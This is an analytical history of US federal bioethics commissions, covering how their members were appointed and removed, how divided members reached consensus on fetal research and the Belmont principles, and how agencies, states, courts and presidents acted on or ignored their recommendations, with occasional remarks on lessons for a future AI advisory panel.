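Laws that require "distinguished" members from listed professions offer little protection against political or poorly qualified appointments. Gray thought that Reagan's appointees had stronger political than substantive qualifications, but he did not treat the problem as purely Republican. Some observers thought that Carter's appointees were less qualified than their staff. In 1974, Senators Edward Kennedy and James Buckley, who had negotiated a compromise on fetal research, visibly influenced the choice of members for the National Commission.

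### The departure of Blackburn and May

On 27 February 2004 the White House ended the terms of two members of the President's Council. Elizabeth Blackburn was a cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and William May was an emeritus professor of ethics. Both supported therapeutic cloning, the creation of cloned human embryos for medical research, which President Bush opposed. Three new members filled their seats and one that had been empty since 2002.

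Blackburn said the White House had dropped her because of her opinions. *Reason as Our Guide* (2004), which she wrote with Janet Rowley, a cancer geneticist who was still a member of the council when it appeared, described how the two had agreed to serve. Both knew that Bush disagreed with them and that they would be in a minority, and they accepted only after he and the council's chairman, Leon Kass, assured them that the council would integrate their views into its statements. They then asked for changes to *Beyond Therapy* and did not get them. For example, the report quoted a researcher who said that the real goal of ageing research was "to keep people alive forever", and the council declined their request to add quotations from more representative scientists.

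According to a Washington Post story reproduced in *Strange Way To Run An Ethics Board* (2004), a White House spokeswoman said in explanation that the two members' terms had expired in January and that they were on "holdover status". When a reporter asked about the other members, she said that all their terms had expired too.

In *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (2004), in the Washington Post, Kass called the charge of stacking the council "malicious and false". Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past* reprints the passage in which he denied that Blackburn's opinions had anything to do with her replacement. He wrote that the council was turning from reproduction and genetics to neuroscience, and American Medical News' *Membership shifts for bioethics council* (2004) reported his view that Benjamin Carson, a neurosurgeon, would be more useful for that work. Kass also hinted that Blackburn's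 attendance was poor. Slate found that she had missed about half the meetings, though she said she had spent a great deal of time on the written reports.

May's case is less clear. He said in a statement that he had never planned to serve more than two years and that the experience had been a "great pleasure". Kass told the Baltimore Sun that May had wanted to leave, but May told the same newspaper that leaving had not been his choice. Both of May's statements could be true if he meant to leave soon and the White House acted first.

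The choice of replacements is the strongest evidence against Kass's account. The other two new members, Diana Schaub and Peter Lawler, were political scientists, so a turn towards neuroscience does not explain why they were chosen. Kass wrote that the new members' views on matters before the council were "completely unknown". But Reason's *Leon Kass Learns to Spin* reported that he and Schaub had sat on the same panel in October 2002, where she called cloning for research "slavery plus abortion". According to Slate, Carson's name was on a petition against all human cloning, while Lawler opposed abortion but said he did not oppose therapeutic cloning.

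Kass had a better case about the council as a whole. Gilbert Meilaender, a Christian ethicist who served on it throughout, argues in *On Bioethics in Public* (The New Atlantis) that no earlier US commission was so deeply divided. But an evenly divided body is also the easiest to sway by replacing a few members. When the council first met, Ronald Bailey of Reason predicted that its 18 members would split 9–9 on embryonic stem cell research and 10–8 against therapeutic cloning. Replacing two supporters of therapeutic cloning with people who mostly leaned the other way could change the majority, whatever the White House intended.

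Nobody has produced a document showing why the White House chose these two. Even if the motive was innocent, the arrangement was poor. Once all the terms had expired, every member served at the president's pleasure, and any member who criticised a draft had reason to worry about the consequences. Single, non-renewable terms would have removed that worry and spared the White House suspicion about its motives.

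### Legal requirements for balance

The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *President's Council on Bioethics* (2004) that the changes violated the spirit, if not the letter, of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This 1972 law, which applied to every US bioethics commission, requires the government to keep its advisory committees balanced.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and appointed new ones. Federal judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee probably did not meet the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement to be "fairly balanced" (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). Only six of its 15 members, he found, appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines (AJMC, 2026). In March 2026 he suspended 13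 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken.

At an appeal hearing in October, a government lawyer said the order had left the committee unable to meet, because a court might block any further appointments as well (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One of the appeal judges said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

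Murphy could at least compare the members' experience with the committee's charter, which called for expertise in vaccines. A judge would find it much harder to define balance on an ethics commission, where qualified people disagree about the moral status of an embryo.

### Who should appoint the members

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already proposed taking most appointments away from politicians. In Issues in Science and Technology in 2003, he complained that the Bush administration had chosen the council's chair, staff director and members to reflect the president's opposition to abortion, and had then settled its policies on cloning and stem cells without waiting for the council's advice. He later organised a letter of protest about Blackburn and May, which more than 170 bioethicists and ethics experts signed.

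Under Caplan's plan, the National Academies (private bodies of leading scientists that advise the government) or other academic associations would appoint a majority of the commission. The president and Congress would appoint the rest, and Congress would approve the chair. The commission would outlast any single presidential or congressional term. It would earn public trust on less contentious subjects before taking up abortion, cloning or embryo research.

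Caplan's first example of a calmer subject was national health insurance, but Reagan's appointees had fought hardest with the President's Commission's staff over access to health care. A long-lived commission would also stay independent only if the law limited the president's power to remove its members. Wagner and Olds describe how the White House dismissed 22 members of the National Science Board by email in April 2026, including several whom President Trump had reappointed in his first term.

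The plan also assumes that academic bodies are neutral, which opponents of embryo research deny. In *Federal Bioethics Commissions and Bias Against the Unborn*, published by the Charlotte Lozier Institute, Richard Doerflinger reviewed seven federal bodies that had advised on embryo or fetal research. The institute opposes abortion, and Doerflinger had testified for the Catholic bishops before the bodies convened after 1980. He concluded that at least five of the seven were heavily biased towards researchers' goals. He argues that their moral premises differed so much from those of the administrations they advised that their recommendations were useless.

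One of his examples is Ryan, the National Commission's chair, who had founded an abortion service at a teaching hospital and had worked on fetal research himself. (Doerflinger says HEW appointed Ryan as chair, but Gray, who worked for the commission, says the members elected him.) Another is the first meeting of the 1994 NIH embryo research panel, where the chairman told members that their job was to recommend kinds of research for funding and that anyone who disagreed with that goal should resign. Nobody resigned. The Academies also took a side in 2002, when they published a report that favoured allowing research on cloned embryos while the President's Council was still debating the question.

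Meilaender makes a broader version of this complaint, drawing on the sociologist John Evans, who argued that early bioethics commissions protected science from public control by moving oversight from elected legislators to advisers who worked in bioethics. If Evans is right, Caplan's plan would make the problem worse.

A government that follows Doerflinger's standard and appoints only people who share its premises will learn little about how others see its policies. Sharing the president's general outlook also does not guarantee influence. President Clinton supported abortion rights but rejected the 1994 panel's proposal to create embryos for research.

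Neither man's proposal would produce a neutral commission, because no appointing body is neutral about embryos. Dividing appointments between institutions with different interests would at least stop one of them from controlling the result. But an evenly divided appointing body can deadlock, as a congressional board of six senators and six representatives did in the 1980s.

### Strong members and strong staff

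The National Commission's members controlled its reports. After each monthly meeting, the staff wrote a draft from the transcript and sent it to members ten days before the next meeting. Members often checked the draft line by line to make sure it recorded exactly what they had agreed. Most of the staff were career government employees who were used to this role.

The staff led the work of the President's Commission. Abram chose Alexander Capron, a nationally known expert on law and medical ethics, as staff director. Capron recruited professionals in law, philosophy, sociology and medicine, and was the main author of several reports. The staff worked out their own answers to the problems and then tried to persuade the commissioners, whose meetings felt more like supervising work that others had done.

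Gray concludes that a strong staff can make up for a weak commission, and vice versa. When no member of the National Commission cared about a topic, the staff usually gave it little attention too, and the report was superficial. Capron, by contrast, assigned staff to every topic, and their professional reputations depended on the results. This may be why Gray found no complete failures among his commission's reports.

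A staff with its own reputation to protect is also harder to manage. Some of Capron's staff still resented his handling of *Defining Death* a decade later, and others complained that commissioners had weakened their drafts. The National Commission had less of this trouble because its staff did not expect the reports to express their own views.

Commission members who meet once a month can lose control of what their reports say unless they have the time and authority to insist on changes. The National Commission's members had both. Blackburn told Slate that when she objected to the science in drafts from the President's Council, she was "pushing against a force that did not want to hear".

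## How divided members reached agreement

The National Commission's members controlled their own reports, but they were deeply split over abortion, and Congress had ordered them to begin with research on living fetuses.

### Fetal research in four months

In 1973 the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion, and some legislators feared that scientists would experiment on fetuses that women had decided to abort. The House voted 354 to 9 to prohibit federal health officials from funding research on a fetus that was outside the womb and had a beating heart. The Senate preferred a temporary ban, which the final Act adopted. The Act prohibited research connected with abortion until the commission made its recommendations, except for research intended to keep a fetus alive.

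The members of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects took office on 3 December 1974 and had until 30 April 1975 to submit recommendations on fetal research. Their report, *Research on the Fetus* (1975), describes seven meetings devoted mainly to the subject. In February the members heard 23 witnesses, and in March they questioned ethicists with a wide range of religious and secular views who had written papers for them. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, analysed where those papers agreed. A review of more than 3,000 scientific publications found that most of the research either tried to help a fetus or studied normal development, which left much less to argue about. The commission submitted its recommendations on 21 May, three weeks late, according to the Federal Register (1975).

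Members readily accepted research meant to treat the fetus or the pregnant woman. They also agreed that other studies should expose a fetus to no more than minimal risk, and that a woman's decision to have an abortion did not reduce the protection her fetus deserved. But they disagreed about what equal treatment required. Some thought that researchers should do nothing to a fetus about to be aborted that they would not do to one going to term. Others replied that the abortion changed the risk. For example, a drug that crosses the placenta might injure a fetus two months after the injection, but not one that was aborted within two weeks.

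The members left this argument unsettled and recommended that a national review body decide on any study that raised it. The Ethics Advisory Board had that job, but HEW did not convene it until 1978 and closed it two years later. An AI panel that refers its hardest question to a future body also risks that the body will start late or be shut down.

Ten of the 16 recommendations received no votes against. The table shows the votes on the disputed points. Some members were absent or abstained, so the totals are below 11.

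| Recommendation | Vote |
|---|---|
| A father may veto research on a pregnant woman that is not meant to treat her, when no abortion is planned | 8–1 |
| He may also do so when an abortion is planned | 5–4 |
| Research before an abortion may proceed within the general limits, with national review of hard cases | 8–1 |
| Research during an abortion, or on a living fetus outside the womb that cannot survive, may proceed under stricter limits | 8–1 |
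| The design of a study should not determine a doctor's advice on whether, when or how to have an abortion | 6–2 |
| Research on abortion techniques may continue as the law permits | 6–2 |
| The government should lift the ban on fetal research immediately | 9–1 |

David Louisell, a law professor at Berkeley who opposed abortion, published a dissent in the same volume. He called the national review body an "escape hatch" from the rules that protected everyone else. He rejected the argument that these fetuses "will die anyway" because the same could be said of all of us. He also complained that the members had adopted the recommendation on abortion techniques at their last meeting without preparation. But he praised much of the report, especially for showing how much of the research was therapeutic. Karen Lebacqz, a Christian ethicist, added a separate *Statement of Commissioner Karen Lebacqz*,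 which she described as mostly elaboration, with some points of dissent.

When Gray surveyed former members and staff, some cited this willingness to publish dissents, rather than settle for a bland consensus, as a reason for the commission's success. Publishing dissents probably made agreement easier on everything else, since Louisell could support most of the recommendations without appearing to accept the two he thought immoral. Nine of Gray's 12 respondents said that the background papers had helped the fetal report, while five said that lack of time had hurt it. Gray also thought that dining together on the Friday night of each two-day meeting had helped the members work together.

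### The Belmont principles

The deadline forced the commission to advise on fetal research before it had studied the ethics of research in general. It therefore adopted interim principles: minimise harm, treat people fairly, and respect research subjects by requiring their informed consent. These are close to the three principles of the Belmont Report, which HEW's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reprints in *Read the Belmont Report*.

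Respect for persons means that researchers must let people who can make their own decisions do so, and protect people who cannot. In practice this requires informed consent, which the commissioners divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A subject must learn the purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives, understand them, and be free from threats or excessive rewards. The commissioners suggested telling subjects what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. This may be more than a patient would ask, because a volunteer accepts risks that medical care does not require.

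Beneficence is an obligation to avoid harm, maximize the possible benefits of research and minimize its possible harms. A review board applies it by comparing risks with benefits, though some treatment is too brutal for any benefit to justify. The board should ask whether the study needs human subjects, whether researchers could reduce the risks, and whether their estimates fit the available evidence.

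Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. In the nineteenth century, poor patients on hospital wards served as subjects, while the improved treatments went mainly to private patients. The principle therefore governs how researchers select subjects. Researchers should not choose prisoners, welfare patients or members of a racial minority because they are easy to find or manipulate, and should generally choose adults before children.

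The commissioners admitted that the principles would not settle every dispute. Respect for persons, for example, seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer for research and protecting them from pressure to volunteer. The report did not rank the principles, so a board has to use its own judgement when they conflict.

### How the commission drafted the Belmont Report

The members chose the three principles during a four-day retreat in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont conference centre. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at Georgetown University, joined the staff afterwards to write the report. In a 2004 HHS interview, he recalled asking Michael Yesley, the staff director, what the principles meant. Yesley replied that he wasn't sure, that he doubted the commission was sure, and that Beauchamp's job was to find out.

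According to Beauchamp, the members agreed completely on "three words" but not on what the words meant or how they were related. He had heard that they considered as many as seven principles at the retreat. Kenneth Ryan, the chair, refused to reopen the choice because doing so would have started a new discussion. The members found Beauchamp's draft too philosophical and told him to remove references to thinkers such as Kant and Mill, so that people on review boards would read it. Over almost two years, the draft became shorter and less theoretical.

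Shortening it did not remove every difficulty. Beauchamp argued at the time that respect for persons mixed two different things, a person's freedom to choose and the duty to protect people from harm, but he did not prevail. Albert Jonsen, a commission member who was then a Catholic priest, said in another 2004 interview, HHS's *Albert Jonsen*, that the commission applied justice only to the selection of subjects because it had seen abuses there.

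Neither Beauchamp nor Jonsen expected the report to matter much. Beauchamp thought he had been given the assignment nobody else wanted, and Jonsen considered it secondary to the reports that recommended regulations. Their memories of the final edit differ. Beauchamp described a day at NIH with Jonsen and Toulmin, while Jonsen remembered typing the text at his home in San Francisco with a larger group, so there may have been two sessions.

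### Agreement on cases

Toulmin, who worked on the commission's staff, wrote in 1981 that the members usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations. When they explained their reasons, however, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones, and they could not agree "why they agreed" (quoted in Benjamin, 1995, *The Value of Consensus*).

In their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Jonsen and Toulmin built a theory on the observation that members who disagreed about principles rarely disagreed about what to do. If the members had deduced their recommendations from their principles, they should have disagreed about the recommendations too, so they must have been more certain about the cases than about the principles. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral knowledge begins with clear examples of right and wrong, such as obvious cruelty or an obvious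 lie. People then judge harder cases by comparing them with the clear ones, a method called casuistry.

The fetal research report partly fits Toulmin's theory that members agree more easily on particular cases than on principles. The members began with research meant to treat a sick fetus, which almost everyone accepts, and moved step by step towards cases that differed from it. At the most difficult point, however, they agreed on a principle, equal protection for all fetuses, but disagreed about how to apply it to particular experiments. The Belmont retreat does not fit the theory well either, since the members there agreed on the names of principles before working out what they meant.

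Agreement without shared reasons is still an achievement. Benjamin compares it to what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same rules of justice, each for their own reasons. A government can act on such an agreement without deciding whose philosophy is correct. But Jonsen and Toulmin both took part in the events they used as evidence, and a pattern from one commission cannot by itself support a general theory of ethics.

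### Did the appointments produce the agreement?

The members may have agreed because officials had chosen people who already thought alike. Nine of the eleven worked at universities or teaching hospitals. A Catholic and a humanist from such institutions might disagree about God and still share many assumptions about the value of research. Benjamin raises the same doubt about an international group that met in 1988 to write guidelines on stopping medical treatment. The group called its guidelines a "consensus", but its members were all physicians, bioethicists and medical economists, and nurses and patients might have disagreed.

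Appointments clearly affected the close decisions. The father's veto in cases where an abortion was planned passed by one vote, and a commission with several members like Louisell would probably not have approved research on fetuses about to be aborted. But the choice of members does not fully explain the agreement, because Louisell accepted much of the report even though his views on abortion were far from those of most of his colleagues.

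Some members of the President's Commission also changed their minds, according to its staff director. He said they began work on *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* believing that doctors must never withdraw such treatment. They already agreed that patients could refuse treatment that would not bring a result they valued, and discussing other cases gradually widened that agreement. His account is hardly neutral, but if it is right, deliberation changed some members' opinions as well as revealing those they already shared.

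Benjamin thinks a consensus deserves moral weight when a broadly chosen group has considered every reasonable position and nobody has dominated or coerced the others. Even then, it only shifts the burden of argument to people who disagree. He also warns of groupthink, in which members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop seriously considering alternatives. The Friday dinners could have encouraged groupthink as well as trust, although the split votes suggest that the dinners did not silence dissent.

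### Weak reasoning behind a consensus

Morris Abram, who chaired the President's Commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf argued in 1984 that a commission must be nearly unanimous to have any effect. A court or legislature can act on a bare majority, but a commission can only persuade, and if its members disagree, they merely "voice possible arguments".

The dispute over *Defining Death* shows that a commission can give up debate to reach unanimity. The commission proposed that a person is dead when either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. Critics offered other definitions, including permanent loss of consciousness. Gray found that the disagreement over these alternatives was largely within the staff. One former staff member told him that the director had "clear and fixed ideas" and wanted as little controversy as possible. Gray also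 reports a feeling that power, rather than argument, had decided the matter.

Gray notes that published critiques support the objections of those who lost the argument, although people who lose often remember the process as unfair. A white paper on the determination of death, published by the President's Council in 2008, also supports these objections. Most Council members kept the whole-brain standard but replaced its main justification, that the brain integrates the workings of the body. The 1981 commission seems to have reached a durable rule with a poor explanation. State legislators mainly needed the rule, but a poor explanation causes more trouble later, when doctors meet a case that the rule did not anticipate.

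The compromise in *Securing Access to Health Care* was worse because it weakened the recommendation itself. Benjamin cites Ronald Bayer's complaint that the commission took away the strongest political language available to people without care when it replaced a right to health care with an obligation of society. Another critic, Baruch Brody, thought the commission should have presented several theories of justice, shown what each implied, and asked the public to choose.

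Some committees that could not agree on a policy have described the competing principles instead. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that did this after spending two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse life-saving blood transfusions.

### The 2002 cloning report

President Bush told his Council on Bioethics that it need not seek consensus. Leon Kass, its chairman, believed members would understand a question more deeply by setting out competing moral positions than by trying to agree. The council's first report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), considered seven policies and treated cloning to produce a child separately from cloning embryos for medical research. Seventeen members took a position.

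| Cloning to produce children | Cloning for medical research | Members recommending |
|---|---|---|
| Professional self-regulation | Professional self-regulation | 0 |
| Ban | No federal rule | 0 |
| Ban | Regulation | 7 |
| Regulation | Regulation | 0 |
| Ban | Ban | 0 |
| Ban | Four-year moratorium | 10 |
| Moratorium | Moratorium | 0 |

All 17 members wanted to ban cloning to produce children. The count of zero votes for a ban on both kinds of cloning is misleading, because some of the ten who recommended a moratorium would have preferred a permanent ban but joined colleagues who wanted more time for debate. So even this council produced a compromise, though only among ten members, who had different reasons for supporting it. The members also published individual statements, and the report gave the moral arguments for and against research cloning at length.

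The National Commission gave officials recommendations they could turn into regulations, and HEW lifted its own moratorium on fetal research within three months of receiving them. The President's Council gave Congress a well-argued account of the dispute, but each side could use it to support what it already wanted, since supporters of a moratorium could cite the majority and scientists could point out that the council had not recommended a permanent ban. Congress enacted neither recommendation.

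Brian and Cook‐Deegan credit the council with showing the value of stating competing arguments clearly, and they think its worries about seeking consensus for its own sake were valid. According to The Hastings Center's *The Next President's Council on Bioethics*, however, President Obama's officials favoured a successor that would focus less on philosophy and more on practical policy advice.

An agency writing a rule for companies needs to know what to permit, even if panel members disagree about the reasons, so it will get more help from the National Commission's method of seeking agreement on recommendations. A legislature deciding whether to allow a technology at all may learn more from a report like the council's, which set out its members' disagreements, especially if a panel could agree only by using vague language. A panel can do both in one report, as the National Commission did when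 it printed the votes and Louisell's dissent beside its recommendations.

### Meetings in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to have balanced membership, announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and make their records available. Officials can close a session for certain reasons, such as protecting national security or trade secrets. An AI panel would probably need these exceptions often if it examined companies' unreleased models.

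Open meetings were still new when the National Commission began, and some people worried about them. Gray reports broad agreement afterwards that having journalists and the public present had improved the process. His respondents also liked public hearings, where outsiders could testify. Across the National Commission's ten reports, they described hearings as helpful 26 times and harmful five times. The figures for the President's Commission were 22 and four. The exception was the National Commission's work on psychosurgery, where activists disrupted a hearing and forced it to end.

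Closed meetings may make it easier for members to trust each other. The National Commission's members did compromise on abortion with reporters watching, but they also had private dinners.

By law, the commission's meetings were open to the public, but the staff offices, where much of the writing took place, were not. Beauchamp told HHS that the commissioners' discussions of the Belmont Report in meetings would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. He and Yesley went over the text almost every day and cut many passages before any commissioner saw them.

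## How recommendations became law or were refused

After a commission agreed on its recommendations, someone else had to act on them. Most of the National Commission's recommendations went to one official, the Secretary of HEW, who could turn them into regulations without asking Congress. The President's Commission often addressed state legislatures, judges and hospitals. Later panels on fetal tissue, embryos and cloning needed the agreement of a president or Congress, and often didn't get it.

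### The duty to respond

The National Research Act of 1974 gave the Secretary two deadlines for answering the National Commission. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, he had to publish it in the Federal Register and invite written comments. Within 180 days of publication, he had to decide whether the proposed action was "appropriate to assure the protection of human subjects" in research that his department conducted or supported. If he decided it was not, he had to publish his decision with "an adequate statement of the reasons". If he agreed with the commission, he had to act "as expeditiously as is feasible".

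The full text, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprints, left the Secretary considerable leeway. The deadlines, 240 days in all, applied only to his decision on a recommendation, so he could accept it and then spend years writing the regulation. The section set no penalty for a late decision. The Act also required the commission to close 30 days after its final report, up to seven months before decisions on its last recommendations were due.

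In the 1978 law that created the President's Commission, Congress placed a similar duty to respond on any federal agency that the commission advised to change its rules or policies. The commission also had to publish a yearly list of its recommendations and what agencies had done about them. But the law did not count Congress or the courts as agencies, so neither had to respond.

### Fetal research and the 1974 ban

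Fetal research was the first test of the duty. Congress had added further pressure in the Act, which gave the commission only four months to report and banned funding for most fetal research until it did. Scientists who wanted the ban to end had a reason to want the report quickly. The ban would end whatever the commission recommended, so a Secretary who disliked the recommendations could not prolong it by failing to answer. He could, however, keep a separate moratorium that HEW had imposed.

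The commission submitted its recommendations on 21 May 1975, and HEW published final rules on 8 August, 79 days later. (The Office of Technology Assessment dates the rules to July, but a departmental charter it reprints gives the August date.) The Office attributes this "startling speed" to the duty to respond. But the Secretary could have waited until mid-January 1976 and still met his deadlines, so the duty cannot be the whole explanation. HEW probably also wanted rules in place before it started funding this research again. Commission members who disagreed about abortion had also agreed on most of the recommendations, which made the decision easier.

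Congress later prohibited part of what the commission had allowed. The 1975 rules let an ethics board waive some protections for a particular study. In his history for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, Doerflinger describes a waiver for tests of the fetoscope, an instrument for looking at a fetus in the womb. The subjects were poor Black or Hispanic women in Los Angeles who had already decided to end their pregnancies, and the procedure killed some of the fetuses. He says this case prompted Congress to pass a law in 1985 that barred federally funded researchers from exposing a fetus to greater risk because the woman intended to abort it. David Louisell had asked for the same rule in his dissent ten years earlier.

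### The Common Rule

HEW acted more slowly on the commission's other reports. It issued rules on research with prisoners in November 1978, two years after the commission's report. Its successor, HHS, revised the general rules on consent and review boards in January 1981, drawing on the Belmont principles and the commission's study of those boards. The commission reported on research with children in 1977, but HHS did not finish the resulting rules until March 1983.

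According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the duty to respond seemed to work only while the National Commission existed, and the department began to ignore it afterwards. That judgment is a little harsh, since HHS completed two important sets of rules after the commission closed. But a commission that still met every month could have asked publicly why the rules on children were taking six years.

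The HHS rules applied only to research that HHS conducted or funded. In its first report on human subjects, in 1981, the President's Commission recommended that every federal agency adopt them as a common core. Under the duty to respond, the agencies had to decide by some time in 1982 whether they agreed, but they had no deadline for carrying out the recommendation. An interagency committee started work in 1982 and published a model policy in 1986 and a proposed rule in 1988. In June 1991, fifteen departments and agencies issued the final version, the Common Rule.

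Nobody seems to have opposed the idea on principle. The delay probably arose because so many agencies had to agree on the same wording and then issue it separately. Even then, the rules were not fully uniform. Twenty years later, President Obama's commission was still asking for changes to bring the Common Rule into line with the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which spell out the responsibilities of individual investigators.

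The agencies began the first major revision of the Common Rule in July 2011, when they asked the public to comment on a list of possible changes. They published the revised rule in January 2017, and researchers had to comply with most of it from January 2019. It ended yearly review for many low-risk studies and required most studies run at more than one US site to use a single review board. President Obama's commission had supported reducing both yearly review and review by multiple boards, according to *Recommendations for review boards* (2012), a trade-press summary of its advice. However, the commission deserves little credit for the changes, because the agencies had suggested them first.

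An AI rule that needed the agreement of fifteen agencies could easily take as long. By the time the agencies issued it, the models that prompted it would be several generations old.

### Brain death and the states

The President's Commission concluded that state law should continue to define death. To get a uniform definition, it therefore had to persuade fifty legislatures, none of which was required to respond.

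The American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a national body that drafts model laws for the states had each proposed a different statute defining death. Before it published *Defining Death*, the commission worked with all three on a single text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which they endorsed in place of their own versions. The Act set out the commission's two-part definition of death and left the choice of tests to "accepted medical standards". In November 1981, the Journal of the American Medical Association printed guidelines on those tests by more than 50 medical and scientific consultants.

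Afterwards the staff sent the report to members of state health and judiciary committees and testified when asked. Gray recounts that the report happened to come out on the day that members of Congress introduced a constitutional amendment to define the beginning of human life. The coincidence attracted journalists, and the staff director and a commissioner appeared on the television programme Nightline that night.

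By March 1983 a dozen jurisdictions had enacted the statute defining death and about as many were considering it, according to the President's Commission's *Summing Up* (1983). The commission had also asked Congress to adopt the definition for areas under federal jurisdiction, but Congress had not responded. The commission gave the states and Congress the same reasoning, so the quality of its report cannot explain the difference. State legislators heard from their own doctors and lawyers, who needed a clear rule for patients on ventilators who had lost all brain function. Congress had much less reason to hurry because few such cases arose under federal law.

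Brian and Cook‐Deegan exaggerate slightly when they write that all states have adopted statutes modelled on the report. New York accepted the whole-brain standard through a court decision and a health regulation, and New Jersey's statute exempts people whose religious beliefs reject it.

### Life-sustaining treatment in the courts

Cases kept reaching the courts about when doctors could stop life-sustaining treatment, and judges had to decide them with or without advice. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman who had permanently lost consciousness. In 1985 it considered whether to allow the removal of a feeding tube from an elderly nursing home patient with dementia. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the judges said both times that the legislature was better suited to setting general guidelines.

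*Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* was intended partly as guidance for courts, and over 1,000 people asked for drafts before it came out. It recommended that competent patients should be able to refuse even treatment that keeps them alive, and it set out how others should decide for patients who could not. It appeared in March 1983, the month the commission closed. Gray found that reports from a commission's last months are easy to ignore because nobody remains to follow them up. This one was not ignored, probably because each new lawsuit gave a lawyer or judge a reason to look it up.

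The three Supreme Court cases that cited the report were *Bowen v. American Hospital Association*, *Cruzan v. Missouri Department of Health* and *Rust v. Sullivan*. *Cruzan* shows why a citation is weak evidence of influence. The commission thought that when nobody knew what an unconscious patient would have wanted, others should decide based on the patient's best interests. But in *Cruzan* the Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's own wishes before her parents could stop tube feeding.

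In a national survey for *Making Health Care Decisions*, the President's Commission's report on informed consent, 98 per cent of doctors said they usually discussed diagnosis and prognosis with patients, but only 78 per cent of the public said their doctors did so. The report concluded that improvement would have to come mainly from medical training and not from the law. That may well have been right, but it left no official or court with a decision to make.

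### Two sets of recommendations that HHS let drop

HEW received the National Commission's 1978 report on people institutionalised as mentally infirm, and had the same duty to respond to it as to the report on fetal research. It proposed regulations in November 1978 but never completed them, which the Office of Technology Assessment calls a violation of the law. The Act set no deadline for the final rule, but its phrase "as expeditiously as is feasible" can hardly have allowed the department never to issue one.

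In 1982 the President's Commission suggested that HHS try out a small-scale scheme to compensate injured research subjects, but HHS did not. The small number of known injuries weakened the case for such a scheme. Some people who worked on the commission's report thought its recommendations were indecisive, and what Gray's paper calls the "research establishment" opposed them.

Gray thinks both reports failed because the people who controlled the policy did not want to change it and almost nobody outside the government pressed them to. Patients in mental institutions and the few people research had injured were not well placed to lobby. Twenty years after the first report, NBAC wrote its own on much the same problem.

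### Fetal tissue, embryos and cloning

In 1987 scientists at NIH wanted to implant brain tissue from aborted fetuses in patients with Parkinson's disease. The 1975 rules did not specifically cover the use of fetal tissue as a treatment, and HHS no longer had an Ethics Advisory Board to consult. In March 1988 the Assistant Secretary for Health told NIH to appoint a panel and suspended federal funding for such transplants in the meantime.

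The panel had 21 members and met three times between September and December. It voted 17 to 4 that government funding of the research was acceptable with safeguards. (Doerflinger counts 18 supporters, apparently because one member signed both the majority report and a letter of dissent.) The NIH director's advisory committee accepted the report unanimously, and the director agreed with it in January 1989. But in November the Secretary of HHS extended the ban indefinitely.

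The dissenters argued that the government could not separate this research from abortion. They thought that a woman who had chosen an abortion could not validly consent to the use of the remains, and that medical demand for the tissue would lead to more abortions. Ten of the members who supported the majority report signed a statement that the government should consider allowing abortions performed only to obtain tissue if the supply ever ran short. Doerflinger, writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, suggests that after this statement an administration opposed to abortion could easily keep the ban.

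The bans of 1974 and 1988 ended under different rules. Congress set the 1974 ban to end when a report was delivered, even if the Secretary did nothing. The 1988 ban lasted until an official chose to lift it, and no law required the Secretary to respond to the panel. In January 1993 a new president, Bill Clinton, lifted it and told NIH to write guidelines based on the recommendations the panel had made four years earlier.

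Clinton was less receptive to the next panel, the NIH Human Embryo Research Panel. In 1994 it advised permitting the creation of embryos for research. He rejected the advice within hours, and no one was legally required to give the panel a fuller reply. Even the Washington Post had called such research "unconscionable". The panel's chairman had invited dissenters to resign, which probably left the panel with a poor sense of how its advice would sound to others.

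The recommendations that Clinton did adopt did not last long, because Congress soon added the Dickey amendment to the law that funds HHS. The amendment prohibits federal spending on creating embryos for research, or on research that destroys embryos or puts them at serious risk. Doerflinger says it overturned everything the panel had recommended.

NBAC needed Congress to enact its main recommendations on cloning and stem cells. In 1997, after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, NBAC recommended that Congress temporarily ban cloning a child. It did not ask for a ban on cloning embryos for research. Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines. Biotechnology companies supported the narrow ban, while opponents of embryo research wanted to prohibit both kinds of cloning. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning a child, but the two sides could not agree on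 a law.

In 1999 NBAC concluded that the government should fund research on stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment, including extracting the cells, which destroys the embryo. Funding the extraction would have required Congress to make an exception to the Dickey amendment, and it did not. Government lawyers had already decided that federal money could pay for research on the cells as long as private money had paid for destroying the embryos. In August 2001 President Bush restricted funding to cell lines that already existed.

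NBAC had justified destroying embryos partly by arguing that scientists had no alternative. That premise became outdated when researchers learned to reprogram adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones, but NBAC had closed by then. A commission that bases a moral conclusion on the current state of a technology should expect to revisit it.

### President Obama's commission asks for a reply

By 2011 commissions had been recommending changes to research rules for more than thirty years, and the government had often not answered. No law required the government to respond to President Obama's commission, which included requests for a response among its 14 recommendations on human-subjects research.

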